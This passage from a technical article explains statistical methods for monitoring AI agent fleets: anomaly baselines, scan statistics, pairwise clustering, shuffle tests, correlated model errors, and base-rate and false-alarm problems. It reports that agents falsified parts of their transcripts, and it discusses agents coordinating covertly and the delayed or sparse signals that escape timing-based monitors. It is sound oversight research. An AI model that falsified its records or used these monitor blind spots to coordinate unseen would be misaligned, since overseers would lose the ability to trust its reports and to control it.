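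Misbehaviour that was present from the start is even harder to detect, because the baseline includes it. In the METR and Redwood investigation, agents falsified parts of 7% of their transcripts. If agents did this at the same rate while their operator was collecting the baseline, each later instance would have a probability of about 0.07, far too high to be flagged at any practical threshold.

The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* partly avoids this by comparing each step with a baseline built only from successful runs. But a run in which an agent breaks a rule to complete its task also counts as successful unless somebody checks how the agent did it. Because the agent's past runs contain the same fault, the operator has to compare its behaviour with a written rule about what it may do.

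### Unusual does not mean malicious

Even with a perfect measure of improbability, an analyst would face a problem described in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's paper on detecting intrusions into computer networks. They asked why operators rarely used the many anomaly detectors that researchers had built. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and treats whatever differs as suspect. This works only if the training data cover nearly all normal activity, and network traffic varies too much for that.

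Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap". A detector flags activity that differs from the baseline, but the operator needs to know what the activity means. Most odd events in a network are harmless, and each false alert takes up an analyst's time. Researchers also had few realistic datasets for testing how a detector would perform in use.

Language models have narrowed the semantic gap. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, needs no baseline. It gives a language model the user's original request and a list of the steps taken, and the model judges whether the newest step serves the user's goal or a different one. This is much closer to what the operator wants to know than whether the action is rare. A model can also explain an alert in words, as Google's service does. But it is still difficult to tell malice from accident. The part of LumiMAS that identifies the cause of an anomaly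 tended to label attacks as hallucinations, which are facts a model has made up.

The objection about variety still holds for detectors that learn from examples. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs, and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models. None did better than chance, with AUROC values between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the attacks were detectable.

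The detectors had learned the peculiarities of one dataset. In AgentDrift, a text-reading detector's strongest sign of a harmless run was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of harmless training runs and 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, a rule that searched for five fixed phrases used in the attacks scored 0.998.

AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either collection, reached 0.93 on AgentDojo, though this figure may be optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. Its false alert rate still depended heavily on the data. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 4% of the harmless runs in AgentDojo and 31% of those in AgentDrift, which include some designed to look suspicious.

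Testing has improved less than the detectors have. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, a far higher share than an operator is likely to see. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test their detector on data from a second source.

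## Testing whether many systems are acting together

A score for one system cannot show whether several systems acted together. If eight agents contact the same unfamiliar host within an hour, each contact may look only slightly odd, and the analyst has to judge how surprising it is that all eight happened so close together. The contacts may have coincided by chance, or they may have a common cause, such as an update that reached all eight agents. Or the agents may have communicated, directly or by leaving information where others could read it.

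### What each explanation predicts

| | Chance | Common cause | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often events coincide | As often as the systems' separate rates imply | More often while the cause is present | More often after one system has passed something on |
| Which systems take part | A random selection | Those with the same version, prompt, schedule or input | Those with access to the same channel |
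| Order of events | Random | The order in which the cause reached each system | Senders before receivers |
| Content | Whatever their tasks have in common | Whatever the shared source contains | Sometimes details that only one system had |

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of contacting a certain unusual host. If the agents are independent, the number that contact it each hour follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the probability that eight or more do so in the same hour is about 0.00001. That would happen about once in 11 years, so an analyst who saw it could reasonably rule out chance.

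Suppose that a shared update raises every agent's rate tenfold during one hour in a hundred. In those hours the average is ten contacts, and the probability of eight or more is about 0.78. Over all hours, the probability is 0.01 × 0.78 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.008, which is several hundred times higher than before. An alert set at eight would now go off more than once a week, even though no agent has communicated with any other. A baseline that records averages would barely change, because the long-run average has risen only from 1 to 1.09 contacts an hour.

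A very small probability therefore counts against independence, but it does not favour communication over an update. The illustration also shows how little dependence it takes to upset the calculation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two models make the same mistake, and it holds for any two events:

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

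Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two events, and ρ is the correlation between them, which is zero if they are independent. The first term is the probability that both would happen by chance if they were independent, and the second is what the correlation adds. A weak correlation adds little when the events are common. If both probabilities are 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, the chance of both rises from 0.0100 to 0.0109. But if both probabilities are 1 in 10,000, the same correlation makes the two events about a hundred times more likely to happen together.

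In the illustration, the update gives any two agents a correlation of only about 0.00007. That is too small to notice by comparing two agents' logs, but it is enough to make the eight-agent event several hundred times as likely.

### Counting events in sliding windows

The simplest test for coordination uses time-stamped events of one kind, such as contacts with one host. The analyst slides a fixed-length window along the timeline, counts the systems active at each position, and compares the highest count, called a scan statistic, with the number expected. The result is a stretch of time and the systems active in it.

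The window has to slide because fixed clock hours can split a burst. Eight contacts between 10:40 and 11:20 might appear as four in one hour and four in the next. But a sliding window is also more likely to reach a high count by chance. In the illustration with independent agents, by a standard approximation, a continuously sliding hour would reach eight contacts about once every two years, compared with once every 11 years for fixed hours. The analyst therefore has to correct for the number of windows examined.

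Analysts rarely know in advance how long a burst will last, so they try windows of several lengths and need a score they can compare across them. *Exact Asymptotics for the Scan Statistic and Fast Alternatives* (2014) explains that, under a suitable statistical model, scanning amounts to a generalised likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the data fit a raised rate in some window with how well they fit no change. For counts, the usual score for a window with c events when μ were expected is c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ), provided c exceeds μ.

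| Contacts | Window | Expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 hours | 3 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 1 hour | 1 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 0.083 | 15.6 |

The five-minute burst has the fewest contacts but is the hardest to explain by chance. Scanning every length at every position takes a lot of computation, so the 2014 paper also studies faster alternatives.

A test for coordination needs to count distinct systems as well as events. On 31 January 2026, 4,999 near-identical posts appeared within one minute on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had opened that month. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) traces this flood and several smaller ones to two accounts, which one operator probably controlled. A scan that counted only posts would have reported thousands of coordinated events, but counting accounts would have shown that very few were involved.

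Carey Priebe and colleagues extended scan statistics to networks in 2005, using the emails of the energy company Enron. The analyst starts with a record of which accounts or computers contacted which others, then counts the links among each one's neighbours in each period and looks for an unusual rise. This can reveal a group whose members have begun to contact one another even if the total traffic has not changed.

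*Anomaly Detection in Large Scale Networks with Latent Space Models* (2019) tested this scan statistic on a computer network during an exercise in which a red team of testers played the attackers. Most of the attack came from one computer. The statistic either missed that computer or flagged it along with all its connections, and it responded weakly to changes over time. A newer method, which estimated how likely each pair of computers was to connect, detected the computer scanning the network on the first day but largely missed its attacks on the following days.

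Later methods scan connected groups of any shape. An analyst uses past data to give each system a tail probability, then looks for a connected group with more low values than expected. In a group of 20 systems, one on average will fall below 0.05 by chance. Nine would be very surprising if the analyst had chosen the group beforehand, but the search selects groups because they contain many low values. In a network of 10,000 systems, about 500 will fall below 0.05 by chance, and a search can find a connected group that contains many of them. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) found that earlier methods did not account for this and detected real patterns less well as a result. Its method compares each group with the highest share of low values expected by chance in any group of that size.

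### Scoring pairs by the items they share

A window count works when the analyst already knows which host or action to count. Otherwise, analysts compare systems in pairs to find groups. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes an influential example, SynchroTrap, which Facebook used to find fake and hijacked accounts.

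SynchroTrap's input is a list of actions, each with an account, a time and an object, such as the page the account liked or the internet address it used. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and occur within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the share of their actions that match:

Sim(i, j) = |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ|

Here Aᵢ is the set of actions by account i. If one account acted on an object ten times and another eight times, and six of those actions matched, the similarity is 6/(10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. The output is a list of account pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

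Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, too many to compare every pair, so SynchroTrap compared only accounts that had acted on the same object. This would also suit agent fleets, because a fleet of 10,000 agents has about 50 million pairs, but few of them will have contacted the same unusual host. Popular objects still require many comparisons. Some internet addresses in Facebook's data had more than 100,000 users a day, and Cao and colleagues had to split those comparisons into overlapping time windows.

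When comparing agents, it helps to give more weight to rare items, since almost every pair will share the common ones. The items can be hosts, file names, credentials, error messages or odd phrases. One simple weight is −ln f, where f is the fraction of agents that used the item. A host that 9,000 of 10,000 agents contact has a weight of 0.1, and a host that only two contact has a weight of 8.5. The score for a pair is the sum of the weights of all the items the two agents share.

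However, an item may be rare only because it is new. If a software package came out this morning, every agent that updates will fetch a file that was in no log yesterday, and those agents will score as high as a group that is secretly coordinating.

### Finding clusters

The analyst then builds a graph in which each system is a point and a line joins every pair above the threshold. SynchroTrap finds the graph's connected components, which are sets of accounts linked by a chain of lines, and marks the large ones as malicious. In August 2013, it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of the flagged accounts and confirmed that 99% to 100% of those sampled were malicious, depending on the type of activity. The samples came only from flagged accounts, so they do not show how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

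Cao and colleagues expected their method to miss two kinds of attack. An attacker can spread actions over more time or more objects, so that few of them match, or perform them all in one short burst, which gives the method too little to compare. The researchers showed that spreading actions out still limits how many accounts can act on one object without matching too often. For short bursts, they relied on Facebook's existing detectors, which looked for abrupt changes.

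Connected components can also group systems that have little in common. If agent A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three fall into one component even if A and C share nothing. Analysts can check for this by measuring density, the fraction of possible lines that are present. A chain of 20 agents has 19 of the 190 possible lines, a density of 0.1. In a group whose members all did the same things, the density would be close to 1.

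A large fleet also needs a strict threshold. With 10,000 agents, if chance alone links one pair in a thousand, there will be about 50,000 false lines. Each agent will have about ten, and nearly the whole fleet will merge into one component. The chance of a false line between any two agents has to be well below 1 in 10,000 for the components to be small enough to investigate.

Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, took similar steps with 30 days of Moltbook data covering 11,874 agents. They defined a coordination episode as at least k different agents acting on the same post or comment within a set number of minutes, and merged overlapping windows into one episode. They then linked agents that had shared episodes, giving a link more weight for each one. They found that 98.33% of episodes lasted less than a day, partly because the definition counts only activity that begins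 soon after a post appears. They caution that coordination does not imply bad intent and that nobody has verified their labels. A popular post can draw many agents within minutes without any arrangement between them.

The same problem limits how far SynchroTrap's results apply to AI fleets. Its high precision depended on ordinary people doing different things at different times, but ordinary agents often act in sync because a scheduler has started them on similar tasks. In many fleets, the largest and densest clusters will be routine jobs, so the analyst needs to know how much synchrony is normal before treating a cluster as suspicious.

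### Shuffling time stamps

A shuffling test estimates what the records would look like without coordination. The analyst calculates a measure of coincidence for the real logs, such as the number of times two agents acted within a minute of each other. A program then scrambles the time stamps to break any link between the systems, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. The analyst estimates the tail probability by counting, as with an agent's past sessions, but uses the scrambled logs instead of the sessions. With 999 shuffles, this estimate cannot be lower than 0.001.

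The result depends on how the analyst scrambles the times. Suppose two agents each make ten calls a day, and in three cases a call from one comes within a minute of a call from the other. Scattering the calls over the whole day produces 0.14 such cases on average, so three looks extraordinary. But if both agents work only between two and three in the morning, scattering the calls within that hour produces 3.3 cases on average, and three is unremarkable.

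A good shuffle of the agents' action times preserves every pattern the analyst can already explain. One method shifts each agent's whole record in time by a random amount, which keeps the spacing between its own actions. Another exchanges times only between agents with the same schedule, or only within the hours that follow an update. If the real records contain more coincidences than the shuffled ones, the known causes do not explain them all. The rest may come from communication between agents or from a common cause that nobody has thought of.

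Riedl (2025) applied shuffling to groups of ten agents playing a guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, to test for stable individual roles. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved the pattern of that agent's guesses but broke their alignment with the other agents' guesses.

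The real groups showed more collective structure than the shuffled ones, although the agents never communicated. The feedback they all received is a common cause, and the shuffle did not rule it out as an explanation. When Riedl pooled 600 groups, chance was an extremely poor explanation for the results, but only about 3.5% of the groups individually had a tail probability below 0.05, no more than chance would produce. An analyst investigating one incident usually has just one group to test.

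### Why copies of one model coincide

These tests are harder to interpret in AI fleets than in most networks because the agents start out so alike. A fleet often runs thousands of copies of one model with nearly the same instructions. Because they share a model, copies that receive similar inputs tend to make similar choices, including mistaken and unusual ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. In their first dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. In the second, 349 models answered another 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted only the questions both got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Each question in the first dataset had three wrong options, so wrong answers chosen at random would match 33% of the time. The models'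 wrong answers matched 60% of the time. In the second dataset, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after allowing for those similarities. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. An analyst may be wrong to assume that two models with different names are independent.

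More agreement than random choice would produce is weak evidence that systems are acting together, because some wrong answers are more attractive than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A misleading document could similarly cause unrelated models in a fleet to make the same mistake.

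Using models from several families reduces the problem only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This may be because the less similar model in a pair makes more errors of its own.

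Experiments on free choices are more relevant than those on exam questions, because most of what agents do is not answering exams. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants had no reason to match anyone else. Others were rewarded for giving either the same answer as another participant of their own kind or a different one.

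With no reward for matching or differing, two copies of any of the 16 models agreed more often than two people did. When rewarded for matching, copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When rewarded for differing, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people 4%. Pairing different models lowered agreement in all three conditions, as did raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. But even at extreme temperatures, the models remained better than people at matching and worse at differing. Operators therefore can't expect a request for varied behaviour, or a higher temperature, to make copies independent.

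In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested groups of four agents that could not communicate with each other. Each agent had to decide whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if about a third of agents took part. The prompt also contained an identifier, a long random string with no bearing on the task.

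When all four agents received the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of groups with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the agents had chosen independently at the same average rates, they would have been unanimous in 19% and 22% of groups, respectively. The models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had its own random identifier, the groups did about as well as they would have with independent choices.

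Agents can also make the same choice because of their identifiers even when every identifier is different. Many systems use identifiers that begin with the time of creation, and at present these all fall near the bottom of the range. GPT-6 Sol agents with such identifiers took part 95% of the time and Gemini agents 93%, when the target was a third. Even when agents were told to choose at random and independently of the others, groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% and 69% of the time, against an expected 18% and 40%.

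An analyst who looked only at average rates would miss the effect of a shared identifier, because the agents still took part about a third of the time overall. Ezaki and colleagues recommend a more direct check: giving a model the same input repeatedly and measuring how often its answers agree. For the models that followed the threshold rule, repeated answers agreed in 78% to 92% of cases, compared with about half if the choices had been independent. GPT-6 Sol and Google's models also agreed with each other in over 90% of cases when they saw the same identifiers, so a fleet that mixes the two companies' models might still act together, though the researchers did not test mixed groups.

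### Separating a common cause from communication

Analysts can start by comparing agents that differ in model version, prompt or schedule. If 1,000 of the 10,000 agents in the earlier illustration had a new model version, and the version made no difference, the probability that all eight contacts came from those agents would be 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million. If all eight did come from them, the version almost certainly matters. The analyst can then run the scan again on those 1,000 agents alone, using their own higher rate. If eight contacts in an hour are normal for that version, the analyst doesn't need communication between agents to explain them.

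If the eight agents instead have different versions, prompts and schedules but can all write to one shared folder, communication becomes more plausible, and the folder is the place to look for evidence of it.

This comparison fails when every agent has the same version and prompt, when the logs do not record the exact version, or when the agents with the new version are also the only ones using the shared folder. Even agents that are well matched on version, prompt and schedule can share an input that nobody thought to record, such as the timestamps inside identifiers.

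When agents have official message channels, an operator can monitor them directly. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* advises operators to measure message rates and delays, and error rates for each pair of agents. It also recommends automatically mapping which agents contact each other and sending an alert when a new path appears that is not in the design. Such a map covers only the channels that the operator's software records, so it would miss agents that communicate through a page on somebody else's website.

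#### Leads and lags

A message takes effect only after somebody has sent it, so the sender should tend to act first. If agent A acts before agent B in nine of ten episodes, chance is a poor explanation, since A would lead at least nine times with a probability of only about 0.01. A more general measure is time-delayed mutual information, which Riedl also used. It expresses how much an agent's action at one time reduces the uncertainty about another agent's action a set time later:

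I(Aₜ; Bₜ₊ₗ) = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Here l is the delay, a and b are possible actions of agents A and B, and p(a, b) is how often b follows a after that delay. The sum is zero if A's actions carry no information about B's later ones. It tends to be too high in short records, because a few accidental pairings look like a pattern. Riedl limited this problem by sorting guesses into two levels. Analysts can also compare the sum with its value on shuffled data.

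One group of agents can consistently act before another for an innocent reason. If an operator installs an update in one region at 10:00 and in another at 10:30, agents in the first region will always act earlier. The analyst should compare the order of events with the order of the updates. Clock drift can also make one agent falsely appear to act first in quick exchanges.

The length of the gaps between comments can also help detect coordination. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined four Moltbook accounts that had written 32% of all comments in the data. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to a script that posted from each account in turn. If so, the script was the common cause, and the accounts did not need to exchange messages.

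The text of the comments doesn't fit that explanation as well. One operator using one set of instructions should have produced very similar comments, but these were more varied than those of a typical account. Li suggests that there were several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts. The timing is strong evidence that something linked the accounts, but it cannot show how many people were behind them.

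#### Information that only another agent had

The most convincing evidence of communication is an action that depends on information the agent could not have had without it. If an agent uses a long random password that appeared only in another agent's task, the password must have reached it somehow, because neither chance nor a shared model can explain the match. Operators can prepare for this test by giving each agent its own random string and checking whether that string appears in other agents' records.

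The test is weaker for information that a model could produce by itself. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, measured this in the writing of agents that exchanged messages on public wikis. They compared how often an agent used a form when the page already contained it with how often it did so when the page contained only the alternative. For habits such as capital letters and number formats, agents often used the absent form. The probability of doing so, summed over both competing forms, averaged 0.28 for these habits and 0.09 for names coined on the wiki. Two agents that both write "CONFIRMED" in capitals may therefore just be copies of one model, but a shared coined name is better evidence that one agent read the other's text.

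Even a coined name may not prove that two agents communicated. One of those in the study was "R4", for the fourth round of a task, which two copies of a model could plausibly invent separately. Two agents are very unlikely to invent the same random string, but both can get it from a shared cache or a document they both opened, so the analyst has to check what each agent read before concluding that one told the other.

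The test also fails when a message carries almost no information, because a signal that means only "start now" leaves nothing distinctive in the receiver's actions. Agents may also coordinate without a message. In experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, models that earned a reward for matching another participant's answer often reasoned in writing about which answer the other would find obvious. The only trace of such coordination would be in the transcript, if it records the model's reasoning.

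#### Slow or sparse coordination

Tests based on timing need many events close together. Suppose two agents have coordinated only three times, and the agent that the analyst suspected in advance of being the sender acted first each time. The probability of that order by chance is still 1 in 8, and further analysis of which agent acted first in those three episodes cannot strengthen the evidence.

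Delays are just as damaging. Suppose that one agent in the illustration leaves a note about the unusual host, and eight others act on it at random times over the following week. That adds an average of only 0.05 contacts per hour, so an hourly scan will find nothing. A week-long window won't reveal the eight contacts either, because the fleet makes an average of 168 others in that time, and that number varies by about 13 through chance alone.

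A copied random string would still reveal these agents, because that test does not depend on when they act. But the test works only if the logs record what the agents read and sent, and many logs leave that out.

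## Why most alerts turn out to be false

A test for coordination gives the probability that a cluster of events would appear if nothing were wrong. An analyst investigating an alert needs the reverse, the probability that something is wrong given the alert. These probabilities can differ greatly. Even if a detector wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless events, 98% of its alerts can be false.

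### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The gap comes from the base rate, the share of all events that are real problems, whether or not they trigger an alert. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out its effect for a hypothetical computer installation with a couple of dozen users. The installation writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so two of the 100,000 events each day are intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

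Suppose 2 of the 100,000 events in a day are intrusions, and a detector catches both but has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The 99,998 harmless events then produce about 100 false alerts, so only 2 of about 102 alerts are real, a precision of about 2%. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000, the harmless events produce about one false alert, and two of about three alerts, or 67%, are real.

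Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

Precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate (also called recall), and f is the false-positive rate. The term b × d is the share of all events that are real and flagged, and (1 − b) × f is the share that are harmless but flagged.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
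|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1.4% |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |

With a base rate of 2 real problems per 100,000 events, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. A detector must be about 50,000 times as likely to flag a real problem as a harmless event before half its alerts are real.

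People tend to overlook how rare a condition is when they interpret a positive test result. In a medical example from Axelsson, a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

The same arithmetic applies to published results on AI agents. In the LumiMAS tests, where half the logs contained failures, the average error rates imply that about 74% of alerts were real. With the same error rates in a fleet where one run in 10,000 fails, about one alert in 3,500 would be real.

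### What Axelsson assumed

Axelsson had no measurements of how often intrusions happen and said the rates were subjective. When most alerts are false, precision is roughly proportional to the base rate, so four intrusions a day instead of two would raise precision from 2% to about 4%. Most alerts would still be false, but a hundredfold error in the base rate would change the conclusion.

The unit of analysis matters as much. Axelsson counted ten records as one event and acknowledged that this suits quick attacks better than slow ones. An intruder who works for a week under a stolen identity leaves far more than ten records, which gives a detector more evidence. A false-positive rate also means little unless its unit is stated. If a detector wrongly flags one tool call in 1,000 and an agent's session has 100 calls, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless sessions.

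Later measurements contradict Axelsson's assumption of one or two attempted intrusions a day. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115 million alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, recorded from April 2018 to July 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, at least 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, or thousands a day. There were only 11 successful attacks in the whole period, far fewer than Axelsson supposed. The centre's precision was therefore at least 27% if any hostile act counts as a real problem, but Yang and colleagues could connect only about 0.01% of alerts with a successful attack.

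Axelsson found that the published false-positive rates of detectors at the time were often ten to a thousand times too high for the example installation. The anomaly detectors did worst, while some detectors that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to the required rate. Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

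### A million tests a day

Analysts also get false alerts because they run so many tests. In the earlier illustration, a host that averaged one contact an hour had about a 0.00001 probability of receiving eight or more in an hour. An analyst who checks 50,000 such hosts every hour runs 1.2 million tests a day, and about 12 of them will find eight or more contacts by chance alone. If shared updates raise the probability to 0.008, there will be more than 9,000 a day.

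Those 9,000 alerts would arrive in bursts. If one update affected contacts with every host at once, about 39,000 alerts would go off in a single hour roughly every four days, with very few in between.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable probability of a false alert by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alert a day below 5%, the analyst flags a cluster only if its probability is below 0.05/1,200,000, or about 0.00000004. In the illustration, that raises the threshold from 8 contacts to 11. The guarantee holds no matter how the tests depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

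A higher threshold misses more real events. Suppose eight agents are working together and all contact one host in the same hour. A threshold of 8 always catches them, but a threshold of 11 catches them only if at least three ordinary contacts fall in the same hour, which has a probability of about 8%.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be when tests overlap. If an hour-long window slides forward one minute at a time, each position shares most of its contacts with the next. The correction still treats sixty positions as sixty separate tests, so it overestimates the chance of a false alert.

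Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict procedure in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flagged results that are due to chance. The analyst chooses an acceptable share q, sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

where k is its position in the list. The analyst then flags that result and every result before it. Suppose q is 10%, and the six smallest of the day's 1.2 million probabilities are those below, in billionths. All the later ones exceed their limits.

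| Position | Probability (billionths) | Limit (billionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 83 |
| 2 | 20 | 167 |
| 3 | 100 | 250 |
| 4 | 300 | 333 |
| 5 | 400 | 417 |
| 6 | 900 | 500 |

The procedure flags five clusters. A Bonferroni correction with the same 10% would apply the limit of 83 to every cluster and flag two.

Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent tests, and later work showed that it also holds under some kinds of positive dependence. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published a version that is safe for tests that depend on one another in unknown ways. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 1.2 million tests that sum is about 14.6, and the stricter limits would leave only one flagged cluster in the example. Even where the original guarantee holds, it applies only to the average. With dependent tests, there may be no false results on most days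 and thousands after an update, and a team that plans for the average will be overwhelmed then.

Neither procedure can correct a wrong baseline. If the analyst has not noticed that shared updates increase the contact rate, raising the threshold from 8 contacts to 11 only reduces daily alerts from 9,000 to about 5,000. Finding the common cause and giving the affected hours their own baseline would reduce them far more.

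### Choosing between false alarms and misses

For a given detector, a stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more anomalies. Analysts draw this trade-off as a ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the curve. The operator needs a better detector or better records to reduce false alerts without missing more anomalies.

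The AUROC figures that researchers report for agent detectors summarise the whole curve, including false-positive rates of 20% or 50%, which are far too high for a large fleet. When problems are rare, an operator can use only the far left of the curve, where false-positive rates are very low. Axelsson's example required a detection rate of 70% at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Two detectors with the same AUROC may have very different detection rates at that false-positive rate.

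Low precision can still be worth accepting. If an investigation costs $50 and catching a real intrusion prevents $1 million of damage, investigating an alert pays whenever it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being real, so a precision of 0.01% would be good enough. But a team has limited hours, and it cannot investigate 20,000 alerts to find one intrusion, however large the expected saving.

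### False alarms and harmless events

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks, and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The 99% figure is one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". One survey respondent reported that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat, and another reported 50 in 200.

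Alahmadi and colleagues found that interviewees used "false positive" to mean two different things. In a false alarm, the detector reports a security event that did not happen. In a "benign trigger", the detector correctly reports an event that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. One interviewee's example was a rule that detects outdated versions of Java. The rule is right every time, but many companies keep the old versions anyway. Both kinds are false positives in the sense that the alert does not indicate a real problem.

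The distinction may explain why two studies seem to disagree. The 18 members of security operations centres whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed for a 2019 study did not regard false positives as a major problem. Yet 14 of the 20 people in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. Analysts can hold both views if they do not blame a tool for correctly reporting harmless events.

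Some cases fit neither description well. A customer of one interviewee's firm sold a folding table called a "drop table", which is also a database command, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The rule matched the words it was written to match, but nobody had sent a command.

Yang and colleagues went through each category of alert with two of the centre's analysts to measure how common harmless events are. They counted alerts as benign triggers only on clear evidence, and at least 49% of the alerts from 2020 to 2022 qualified. About 2.7 million came from outside firms that the centre had engaged to test its security, and another 2.6 million reported logging failures. A further 24% of the alerts remained unexplained. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented.

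False alarms and harmless events need different remedies. A better rule or a higher threshold can remove false alarms. When the event is real but harmless, the measurement is already correct, so the analyst needs context, such as a list of approved scans or a record of recent changes. One interviewee's team spent time investigating a surge of unfamiliar network traffic before learning that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. An operator that starts a large new job on 2,000 agents without warning its analysts will cause the same trouble, and a better anomaly score will not prevent it.

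Harmless events and failed attacks also make detectors harder to train, because they look malicious but usually need no response. Labeling them as attacks in the training data teaches the detector to produce more alerts of the same kind, while labeling them as normal teaches it to accept activity that resembles an attack. Yang and colleagues knew of no public test dataset that has separate categories for them.

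### Requiring signals to agree

If three independent detectors each wrongly flag one harmless session in 100, all three will flag the same harmless session only once in a million. Salesforce combines several signals on Agentforce, its platform where business customers build their own AI agents. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, March 2026), a conference talk, describes a detector that reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading what customers wrote.

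A written summary of the talk, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, describes a detector for a platform with more than 12,000 active agents a day in 55,000 customer organisations. No two agents behave alike, so a single fixed rule would not fit them. The detector keeps separate baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. It measures how often a session queries the database, what share of the data it reads, and how rarely agents access the fields involved. It then calculates how many standard deviations the session lies from each baseline and combines the scores.

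The team also tried scoring the complexity of each database query, expecting attackers to write complicated ones. It dropped the idea because the agents write the queries themselves, so complexity reflected the agent's design. Counts of calls and of contacts with sensitive data worked better and took less computation.

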